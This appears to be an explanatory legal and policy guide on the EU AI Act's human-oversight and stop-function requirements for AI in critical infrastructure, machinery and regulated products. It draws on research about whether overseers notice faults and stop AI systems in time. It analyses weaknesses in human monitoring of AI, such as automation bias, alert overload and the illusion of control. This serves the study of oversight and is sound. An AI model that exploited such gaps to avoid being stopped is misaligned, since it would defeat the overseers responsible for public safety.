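The European Commission argues that the list of high-risk uses should be targeted and spare most AI systems unnecessary burdens. The European Parliament and Council say in recital 7 of the Omnibus that the old definition of a safety component risked classifying systems as high-risk when the danger did not justify it.

There is a good argument for this. A demand forecast that is 3% too high may cost the grid company money, but engineers already keep reserve capacity for bad forecasts. The public would gain very little if the forecast's provider had to build, test and document a stop function, because the company can ignore the forecast and use yesterday's figures. Strict rules could make networks more dangerous if they discouraged operators from adding useful warnings.

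The Commission correctly observes that a false outage warning does not cause an outage, but it doesn't consider what happens when the AI fails to warn of a real one. If the control room has used the system for three years and cut the number of engineers watching the grid, the remaining engineers may take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. An advisory system can therefore become part of a network's protection through the way people use it, even if the provider sold it as an extra.

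A better rule would probably depend on what the operator has stopped doing because it has the AI. If engineers still make all their old checks, the system is an extra precaution and the Commission's case for excluding it is strong. If the AI has replaced those checks, the high-risk rules should apply even when it only displays a warning. This rule would be difficult to apply because a provider classifies the product before sale and can't know how every customer will reorganise its control room. The provider could at least specify in the instructions which checks customers must keep.

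### Stopping a system that protects people

Under the draft, the duty to supply a stop function applies mainly to AI that protects a network. An overseer who stops such a system therefore removes a protection, whereas a stop button is usually expected to make people safer by halting a dangerous machine.

Suppose the water company's AI monitor sends so many false alarms that the overseer switches it off. The pumps keep running, but if the pressure later rises, nobody gets a warning. A screen with no alarms looks the same whether the network is healthy or the monitor is off. The stop function should therefore show prominently that monitoring has ended, and either switch to simple fixed alarm limits or lower the pressure until somebody restores the monitor.

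A system that performs function (e) triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions, so stopping the AI also disables the safe stop. The provider might put the equipment into its safe condition before disconnecting the AI, or keep a mechanical trip that works without the AI. An overseer would also need a way to cancel a false trip without switching off protection for the rest of the site.

An AI system that only operates the network may carry no stop duty, although a stop button makes the most intuitive sense there. If an AI pump scheduler starts switching every pump on and off each minute, the overseer wants to disconnect it and return to a fixed schedule, which loses some efficiency but no protection. The draft would tend to exclude the scheduler because it optimises costs, unless its failure would endanger people. Rapid switching can send pressure surges through old iron mains, so the provider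 shouldn't assume the scheduler is excluded just because its purpose is optimisation.

Article 6(1b) could correct much of this imbalance if the final guidelines apply it to infrastructure as well as to products. The Commission would need to give only a few examples of AI that directly controls pumps, valves or transformers, and explain how independent protection affects each one. It would also have to explain how Recital 55 fits with the amended article.

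### Systems already in use

Article 111 exempts systems that predate the rules. This may matter more to infrastructure operators, who often keep equipment for decades, than to a company that replaces its recruitment software every few years. The exemption ends when a system's design changes significantly or, for systems intended for public authorities, in August 2030 at the latest.

This means identical systems can face different rules depending on who operates them. Two neighbouring towns might start using the same AI pressure monitor in 2027, one in a water network run by the council's own water department and the other in a network run by a private company. If both operators are critical entities and neither monitor changes, the council's monitor needs to comply by August 2030, while the private company's may never have to. It is less clear which rule applies to a municipal company, because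 the Act doesn't define "public authorities" and many European towns own their waterworks through companies organised under private law.

Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake on the control screen won't qualify, but changing a monitor that only warns staff so that it closes valves by itself almost certainly will.

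Retraining the model on newer data is harder to classify. A provider of a newer system can describe planned retraining in its conformity assessment, but a system from before the deadline may never have had an assessment. An operator that wants to keep its exemption therefore has a reason to put off improvements. It would make little sense for adding a stop function to bring an old system under Article 14, but an operator's lawyers might still want to check whether it could.

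While the exemption lasts, the deployer's duties under Article 26 don't apply either, including the duty to suspend use when the system may present a risk. An operator can still stop a dangerous system, and national safety law may require it to.

### What other EU laws require of operators

Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an operator has nine months after being notified that it is a critical entity to assess the risks that could disrupt its service, so one notified in August 2026 has until May 2027. Operators must also take measures to prevent incidents, limit their consequences and recover from them, and must normally send a first report of a significant disruption within 24 hours. For digital infrastructure, most of these duties come from other laws.

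NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to more operators than the AI Act does under the draft guidelines. It covers most medium-sized and large operators in the same sectors, whether or not they are critical entities, and critical entities of any size. All covered operators must manage cybersecurity risks, including risks from suppliers, and prepare backups and plans for keeping the service running. After a significant incident, they have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. According to White & Case, Parliament and the Council are still negotiating amendments to NIS2.

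Neither directive expressly requires a stop function for AI, and both place their duties on the operator. A grid company whose AI controller falls outside point 2 should still work out how it would run the grid if the controller failed or a hacker took it over. If it plans to return to manual control, it needs a reliable way to disconnect the AI. It should require one in the purchase contract, because Article 14 does not oblige the provider of a system that is not high-risk to supply it.

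## Does it cover AI built into machines and other regulated products?

It covers some of them. From August 2028, Article 14 will apply directly to high-risk AI in products such as lifts, gas boilers and medical devices. It won't apply directly to AI in machinery, trains, cars or drones, though the Commission has to add similar requirements to the machinery rules by the same date. Most machines need an emergency stop whether or not they use AI.

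This product route is separate from the infrastructure route. An AI controller in a waterworks may therefore be high-risk because of the equipment it is part of, even if the draft guidelines exclude it from point 2 of Annex III.

### The two conditions

Article 6(1) sets two conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product that one of the laws in Annex I covers, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment under that law. The Commission notes in its draft guidelines that AI supplied separately from the product, as a software update, an add-on or a remote service, can also qualify.

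AI in a product can be high-risk by this route only if the product is covered by a law listed in Annex I. A plain electric heater comes under the EU's law on low-voltage equipment, which is not on the list, so its AI does not qualify even if a fault could start a fire.

The Omnibus amended the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). A component now performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. A component whose failure endangers people or property still qualifies, whatever its purpose. The Commission's draft predates the change and quotes the old definition, but it explains safety functions in almost the same words as the new one, so most of its product examples should still apply. The draft includes AI whose failure "could" endanger people, while the new Article 6(1b) uses "would". A provider might use the new wording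 to exclude AI that causes harm only in an unlikely combination of circumstances, although the draft already disregards purely theoretical failures.

Some manufacturers can skip the outside assessment in the second condition by applying harmonised standards. The European Commission still treats their products as needing the assessment, because the choice of procedure doesn't make a product less risky. A toy company therefore can't take its AI out of the high-risk class by applying the standards.

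### Five controllers compared

| Controller | Is it a safety component? | Does the product law require an outside assessment? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that times a lift's doors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that adjusts combustion in a gas boiler | Yes, if a fault would endanger people | Yes | Yes, if it is a safety component |
| AI in a Wi-Fi thermostat | Usually not | Usually not for safety reasons | Usually not |
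| AI that varies a pump's speed to save energy | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| AI that adjusts a wind turbine's blades to raise output | Yes, if a fault would let the rotor spin too fast | Probably not | Probably not |

All lifts and gas boilers need an outside assessment, so only the first condition matters for them. The European Commission counts AI that controls a lift's doors as a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone, even if the provider only intends the AI to make the lift run efficiently. AI that decides which of four lifts answers a call would probably not count, since a mistake only makes people wait.

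AI that optimises combustion in a boiler is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire, but AI that learns when the family gets up and heats the house accordingly is not, if a fault could only leave the house cold. Under the draft, the classification depends on what a fault could do in the particular product, so a manufacturer might keep the combustion AI from counting as a safety component by adding an independent device that shuts off the gas in time.

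The thermostat shows how the second condition can exclude something dangerous. If a fault could leave a frail person's flat at eight degrees for a week in January, the thermostat's AI would be a safety component. But a device with Wi-Fi comes under the radio equipment law, which lets manufacturers assess its physical safety themselves. Under the new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment doesn't count if the device needs it only because it might interfere with other radio signals. The thermostat's AI is therefore probably not high-risk under Article 6(1), unless another product law also applies.

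Pumps and turbines are machinery. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, requires outside assessment only for listed categories of more dangerous products, including self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The turbine's AI is meant to produce more electricity. It may be a safety component under the AI Act, because a fault could destroy the rotor, yet need no outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation. If the same company sold a self-evolving AI system to prevent overspeeding, that system would need the assessment and would be high-risk. Under the draft guidelines on infrastructure, too, AI that prevents accidents faces stricter rules than AI that could cause them.

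### Products to which Article 14 does not apply directly

Annex I lists product laws in two sections, and a high-risk system has to meet Article 14 directly only if a law in Section A covers its product. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* page, which shows the lists as amended, now has eleven laws in Section A, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Section B has nine, covering machinery, road and farm vehicles, ships' equipment, railways and civil aviation. The entry for aircraft design covers only unmanned aircraft, so it includes a delivery drone but not an airliner's autopilot.

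AI in a Section B product can still be high-risk, but the classification has few direct consequences. Under the amended Article 2(2), the only parts of the Act that apply are Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing, Articles 102 to 112 and some rules on supervised test environments. Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other laws and contain closing provisions. They don't require any provider to supply a stop function.

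For these products, the requirements are supposed to come through sectoral law. When the Commission writes new technical rules for trains or cars, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, but it does not have to copy them and has no deadline. The EU's legislators expect the sectoral laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". Meanwhile, Article 60a allows member states to let companies test such AI in real conditions. Even before any railway rule based on Article 14 exists, a train manufacturer could therefore find out whether a driver can stop an AI system effectively.

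Sectoral rules still limit what AI in a train or car can do. They cover brakes, steering and the driver's controls, and a driver can override a car's lane assistant by turning the wheel. But these rules may not require a way to disconnect the AI while the rest of the vehicle keeps working.

Article 14 may not apply in full even to Section A products, because the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where product law already has matching ones. It must not reduce the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision. Lifts, for example, already have stop switches for maintenance workers. These halt the lift, but they wouldn't let a building manager disconnect a faulty door controller and keep the lift running on a simple timer, so they would be a poor reason to drop Article 14's stop requirement.

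When a manufacturer of a product covered by Section A of Annex I sells it together with another company's AI safety component under its own name, the manufacturer counts as the AI system's provider. A lift company that buys an AI door controller from a software firm and sells it as part of its own-brand lifts therefore has to make sure that overseers can stop the controller.

### What changed for machinery

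Machinery used to be in Section A, so Article 14 would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B in July 2026, so guides written before then are out of date on this point.

To avoid overlapping rules without lowering protection, EU legislators gave the Commission a firmer duty for machinery than for trains or cars. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's "relevant requirements" for high-risk systems, and Article 14 is among those to consider. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have adopted the acts.

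The word "relevant" gives the Commission some discretion, so it could copy the stop function requirement almost word for word or decide that the machinery rules on stopping already cover it. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either extends the period. If the new requirements were late, Article 14 would not apply to machinery in the meantime, because the move to Section B has already taken effect.

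Until machinery has its own harmonised standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, manufacturers will be able to use those for the AI Act. If a machine's AI complies with them, it will be presumed to meet the new machinery requirements. The European standard on human oversight could therefore matter to robot manufacturers even though Article 14 does not bind them.

### Would a machine still need an emergency stop?

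Article 14 usually covers AI built into machines and other regulated products. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive whose rules on stopping are very similar. Every machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stop commands take priority over start commands. Most machines also need at least one emergency stop device that people can see and reach quickly. The requirements for the device are close to those of ISO 13850, including the exception for machines where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. Hand-held and hand-guided machines are also exempt from the emergency stop requirement.

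In some ways this is stricter than Article 14, because it names the device and defines the exceptions, whereas Article 14 has only the phrase "appropriate and proportionate". A company that makes an AI-guided packing robot has to fit the emergency stop even if its overseers could intervene in some other way.

However, the machinery rules are about stopping the machine, and Article 14 is about stopping the AI. The difference hardly matters for the packing robot, but it matters for a pump that keeps a road underpass dry. If the AI controlling the pump malfunctions during a storm, pressing the emergency stop halts the pump and the underpass floods. The overseer needs to disconnect the AI and leave the pump running on a simple float switch. The Machinery Regulation doesn't clearly require that option, and the Commission should include it in the delegated acts.

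The Regulation also has rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", and these rules will apply about eighteen months before the new AI requirements are due. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. That second rule is fairly close to Article 14, but it doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction or how quickly. Machines that move around by themselves, such as driverless forklifts, have separate rules on supervision, which include stopping them remotely.

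It is debatable whether a model that learns only in the factory is self-evolving. If it isn't, a safety system based on it may not need an outside assessment on that ground, and so may fall outside Article 6(1). In that case, the forthcoming AI requirements would not apply either, because they cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). The machine would still need its ordinary stop controls.

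### When a machine is also part of critical infrastructure

A waterworks pump with a self-evolving safety system could be high-risk both as machinery and as infrastructure. When a Section A product falls into two categories like this, the Omnibus requires the provider to follow the product law's assessment procedure, but it has no such rule for Section B products.

Under Article 2(2), "only" the few listed articles apply to AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) and related to a Section B product. Read literally, this excludes Article 14 even where Annex III would otherwise make it apply. The pump's AI would then not have to meet the December 2027 deadline, while similar AI that needed no outside assessment would.

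Article 2(2) more likely limits only the consequences of Article 6(1) and does not affect Annex III. The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted a system to escape the requirement because it is high-risk for two reasons rather than one. But the literal reading is a serious argument, and the provider of such a pump can avoid the dispute by supplying a stop function from December 2027.

### A general-purpose controller in a waterworks

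A company sells breweries, laundries and greenhouses an industrial controller that learns the normal range of sensor readings and can switch equipment off when readings are abnormal. In 2028, a water utility that is a critical entity connects one to its pressure sensors and lets it stop the pumps before a main bursts. Stopping the pumps is a protective function under point 2 of Annex III, so somebody has to supply a stop function, and who has to do so depends mainly on what the manufacturer wrote about the controller.

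If the brochure offers the controller for "any industrial process", the manufacturer is probably the provider. In paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission treats a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses too, especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, unless its provider consistently excludes them. The manufacturer would then have to supply the stop function with the controller, and the breweries would get that function too. Excluding water networks in the terms of service would not help the manufacturer if its website showed the controller in a pumping station.

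A court might not go that far, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a brochure that never mentions water specifies little. But the manufacturer can easily write a clear exclusion and knows far more about the controller than its customers do.

Now suppose that all the manufacturer's documents clearly exclude use as a safety component in critical infrastructure. If the utility gives the controller a protective role anyway, it changes the controller's intended purpose and makes it high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, the utility then becomes the provider. It must draw up the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment and, because it is also still the deployer, supply the stop function to its own overseers.

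The utility could argue that it has only misused the product, since the Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose. That argument might hold if an engineer connected the controller for an afternoon without telling anyone, but it is much weaker once the utility has approved the new role and relies on it every day. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could help to distinguish these cases.

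Normally the original provider must help the new one by handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. Since the Omnibus, a provider that refuses can be fined. But a provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The sentence that keeps the manufacturer out of the high-risk class can therefore also free it from helping the utility. If the manual only describes the controller as equipment for breweries and does not forbid high-risk uses, the utility still becomes the provider, but the manufacturer probably has to help.

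A third possibility, which many utilities would probably prefer, is for an engineering firm to build the controller into a burst protection system and sell that system under its own name. The firm would then be the provider and would have to supply the stop function. It would also need a written agreement with the controller's manufacturer on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act.

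If the utility does become the provider, the stop function may be the easiest part of its job. Without knowing how the model works, it can fit a switch between the controller and the pumps that disconnects the AI and brings in a fixed pressure limit. It is much harder to explain to overseers when the controller is likely to miss a pressure surge, or to document the manufacturer's training data. The utility should therefore get the manufacturer's cooperation in writing before it connects the pumps. If the manufacturer refuses, the utility would do better to buy a controller whose provider intends it for water networks.

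## Can an overseer notice a problem and stop the system in time?

An overseer can often stop a slow process in time if something draws her attention to the fault, but even with a stop button she can't stop one that does its damage in a fraction of a second. For processes between these extremes, the result depends mainly on how soon she notices the fault, since people are often bad at noticing faults quickly, and on how many other systems she is watching.

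### The time budget

To stop a system, an overseer has to detect the fault, decide to act and give the command, and the system then has to reach a safe state. The stop prevents the harm only if

detection + decision + command + transition < time until harm

The time an overseer has to stop the system starts when the fault begins, which may be long before an alarm sounds. The draft European standard's clause on the "reaction timeframe" probably calls for providers to do this kind of calculation. The figures below are invented to illustrate it.

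| Step | Reservoir overfilling | Overloaded power line | Short circuit on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 min | 3 min | 0.5 s |
| Decision | 15 min | 5 min | 1 s |
| Command | 1 min | 1 min | 0.5 s |
| Transition to a safe state | 5 min | 3 min | 0.05 s |
| Total | 81 min | 12 min | about 2 s |
| Time until harm | 180 min | 15 min | 0.1 s |

The AI starts pumping 400 cubic metres an hour more into the reservoir than the town uses. The reservoir has 1,200 cubic metres of free space, so it would overflow after three hours. The overseer checks the level once an hour, phones a colleague before deciding, and runs the pumps down gradually to avoid a pressure surge. Even if the fault began just after her last check, she can stop the pumps with more than an hour and a half to spare.

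An overloaded power line heats up and sags towards the trees beneath it. Here the overseer has three minutes to spare, but she could lose them if she is on the phone when the alarm sounds. She cannot respond to a short circuit in time, even with a better button or more training, so protective relays have to disconnect the line automatically.

Detection is the least predictable of the four steps. Suppose the AI keeps filling the reservoir because the level sensor has stuck at 60%. If the overseer's screen uses the same sensor, she can check it every hour and not discover the problem until somebody reports an overflow. The comfortable margin in the table depends on the assumption that looking at the screen would reveal the fault.

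*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures involving AI agents, distinguishes between errors that nobody notices, errors that people notice too late to stop, and attempted stops that don't restore human control. One of its examples of an unnoticed error concerns Lovable, a company whose AI agent builds software. The agent wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and let others in. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and a stop button would not have helped because nobody knew there was a reason to press it.

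### How quickly people take over

Researchers seem to have timed drivers far more often than they have timed control room engineers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle and then ask the driver to take over. The review counts takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. In an earlier meta-analysis it cites, the average was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within a typical study, some drivers also took much longer than the rest.

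For this reason, Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the expected takeover time. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets added an average buffer of 6 seconds to an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, giving drivers more than three times as long as the average driver needed. A provider that designs a stop function around the average overseer will leave too little time for a slow one, or for an average one who is tired. But drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms.

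Taking control doesn't end the danger immediately. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. It looks closely at 6,206 in which the driver was not simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when its driver assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

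This corresponds to the transition step in the time budget. A provider that tests only how fast its button responds could miss the most dangerous moment, which may come after the AI has disengaged. But Wang and Zhou recorded only takeovers that happened, so their data can't show how often a driver should have taken over and didn't.

The driving figures are probably optimistic for a control room. A driver has one car, is usually facing the road, and has practised braking for years, whereas a grid engineer may first have to work out which system is at fault and then find a stop function she has never used. But many faults in water and heating networks take minutes or hours to cause harm, so noticing the problem matters more there than a few extra seconds at the button.

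In the worst case, a system alerts its operator when it's already too late. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. It alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. That is less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in the meta-analysis. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop supervising it.

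### Do people notice when an AI is wrong?

Experts often fail to notice when an AI suggests the wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the AI was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

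The AI was simulated, and a real product would hopefully make fewer mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy well below what they achieved without AI. These results apply best to an overseer who sees the AI's interpretation next to the raw data, such as a pressure graph labelled "normal". They apply less to an AI that visibly malfunctions.

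In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report a larger experiment on what makes people correct an AI. They asked 2,784 people to check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants, chosen at random, had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the other participants did. They let more real errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

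The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

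The participants were online workers without a deadline, so the percentages don't carry over to a control room, but the effect of extra work probably does. If pressing stop means filling in a four-page report, some overseers will persuade themselves that the reading looks fine. The results by type of error also suggest that an overseer will notice a pump switching on and off every minute much more reliably than a pump schedule subtly wrong for the season.

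The study closest to Article 14 comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

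The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. But even when the AI rated one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

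The most useful result for a stop function is that the warning didn't work. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and a provider might try to meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual. These professionals had a specific warning about the AI they were using, yet they followed that AI as readily as a fair one. However, they were choosing between people and had no running process to stop or button to stop it with, so the experiment can't show how many would have stopped a system that was causing harm.

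Other studies give less reason to worry about automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was weak or absent where experts did tasks that resembled their real work. An experienced grid engineer may therefore be a better overseer than the online workers in many experiments, though the radiologists were also experts.

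People make mistakes in both directions. But in nearly all of these experiments, participants see an output and are asked to judge it. An overseer on a quiet shift has to notice a fault unprompted, and *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that it measured only people following bad advice. Failing to act because no alarm sounded is a different error, and it matters more for a stop button. Real overseers probably do worse than the experiments suggest with faults that develop quietly, and better with obvious ones.

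### Does a stop button make a bad system look safe?

A law that depends on human oversight could do harm if that oversight is unreliable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't perform the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any worry about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person rather than on the managers and vendors who chose the system.

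Green's example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies that produced the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who decided to use the system were most responsible.

The same could happen with a stop button. For example, a company might sell a pump controller that sometimes misreads its sensors, and tell a worried customer that an engineer can always stop it. If the controller then floods a street, the company's lawyers can point out that the button worked and that the engineer on duty didn't press it.

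Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reply to this kind of criticism in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by setting out when oversight can work. An overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. She lacks the power if the stop button is broken, and she lacks the control if the job is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.

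The night engineer lacked sufficient knowledge if her screen repeated the controller's misreading. Sterz and colleagues add that a person without sufficient power, knowledge and self-control isn't morally responsible for the outcome. In principle, this answers Green's worry about blame. But they caution against treating it as a legal definition, and an employer may still dismiss someone who isn't morally responsible.

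Somebody also has to check whether the conditions hold. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of doing so. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button". This is cheap, but a useless arrangement can pass. Researchers can instead have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect faults and intervene when necessary. This gives real evidence, but it is expensive, may not transfer to another workplace, and may need repeating after an update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing with people when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

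Tests with people also need many trials. If a grid company runs 20 realistic trials and its overseers stop the system in time in all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 trials without a failure. Few companies will run that many, so they shouldn't rely on a person as the only protection against severe hazards.

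These replies concede much to Green. He too wants agencies to produce evidence, open to public review, that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the ZEW institute, concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight that fails its tests.

Green's evidence is weaker against stop functions than against human review of individual decisions. A judge who overrides a risk score has to be right more often than the algorithm when they disagree, while an overseer who stops a pump controller only has to recognise that something has gone badly wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats taking over from a failing system as the least demanding form of oversight, and outperforming both the human and the AI alone as the most demanding.

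His point about legitimacy and blame is harder to answer. The Act places its duties on organisations rather than on the individual overseer, and it requires providers to reduce risks through design first. But a provider of recruitment or pump software assesses its own product, and nothing in Article 14 expressly requires it to watch real overseers try to stop the system. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Gaube and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the two earlier replies, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

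### One overseer, forty systems

Suppose one person oversees 40 AI systems. Each raises one alert every four hours, and she needs six minutes to investigate an alert and decide what to do. Handling the ten alerts that arrive each hour takes her the full 60 minutes, so she has no time to take breaks or watch for faults that don't trigger an alert.

In practice she would fall behind even with fewer systems, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. The table assumes that they arrive at random and that each takes exactly six minutes.

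| Systems per overseer | Alerts per hour | Share of the hour spent on alerts | Average wait before she starts on an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 3 min |
| 30 | 7.5 | 75% | 9 min |
| 36 | 9 | 90% | 27 min |
| 40 | 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |

The wait reduces the time left to intervene. With 20 systems to oversee, it would use up the whole three-minute margin for the overloaded power line. With 36, the line would on average have reached the trees before the overseer opened the alert. Sorting alerts by urgency would help, if the software can tell which ones are urgent.

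Control rooms have had this problem for decades. The American alarm management standard, ISA-18.2, treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as acceptable and about twelve as the most an operator can manage. Guidance from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, sets similar limits, with fewer than six an hour as acceptable and twelve as manageable.

Ten alerts an hour would therefore count as manageable, even though they take up the overseer's whole hour. The limits are based on the number of alarms, not the time each one takes. Twelve alarms an hour leave five minutes for each, which may be plenty for a high tank level but not for working out why an AI has redirected power around a substation. At six alerts an hour, the overseer in this example could look after 24 systems but would still spend 60% of her time on alerts. A deployer should measure how long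 its own alerts take to handle before it decides how many systems to give each person. The draft standard's clause on overload may require something similar.

Giving the overseer fewer alerts doesn't always help. Sterz and colleagues use the example of somebody overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which so little happens that their mind wanders. People also tend to loosen their supervision as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and later give it more autonomy. That may be reasonable with a good agent, but the user then relies more on noticing a problem in time to interrupt.

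### Why an overseer might not press the button

Suppose the overseer sees an odd reading and thinks there is a 10% chance that it's a real fault. Stopping the system would cost her company €20,000, while a real fault would cause €1 million of damage. She should stop the system, since she would be spending €20,000 to avoid an expected loss of €100,000. At these costs, she should stop it whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2%.

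But if she follows this rule, nine out of ten such stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and her manager will see nine bills for €20,000 for each flood she prevents. After the third bill, he may ask her to phone him before stopping the system again, which would add to the decision time. If he doesn't answer, waiting for him could use up the rest of the time budget.

An overseer also has good reason to wait, because stopping an agent at its first mistake may interrupt it just before it would have fixed the problem. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studies errors that AI agents correct themselves if left to continue, and tests ways of predicting which errors these will be. The time budget limits how long the overseer can wait. With the overloaded line, the command and the transition take four of the 15 minutes, so she has to decide by the eleventh minute. The control room screen could show that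 deadline as a countdown, so that she wouldn't have to work it out under pressure.

Overseers hesitate more when their authority is unclear. The Joint Research Centre followed its experiment with interviews and workshops involving 13 of the professionals. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers are a small group, but overseers in a control room probably don't feel much freer. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary authority, but formal authority won't achieve much if staff remember a colleague being punished for stopping the system.

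The overseer's employment status may matter too. McClune's (2026) opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that AI systems penalise the person the Act expects to override them. It describes senior staff who lost their jobs to pay for AI and came back as contractors to supervise it. A contractor whose assignment ends soon has an obvious reason to avoid causing an expensive stop.

### Drills, automatic stops and protection for overseers

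Making stops cheap is probably the most effective way to encourage them. If the pumps fall back to a fixed schedule that costs €200 in extra electricity, nobody will worry much about nine false stops. A well-designed safe state therefore also improves the overseer's judgement, because she no longer has to weigh the risk of a flood against the cost of stopping.

Drills help overseers notice problems and respond faster. A water company could feed a false level reading into a training copy of its control system, without telling the overseer when, and time each step until the simulated pumps are safe. It should plan around its slower results rather than the average. If finding the right screen takes most of the time, the company should improve the screen rather than rely on more training.

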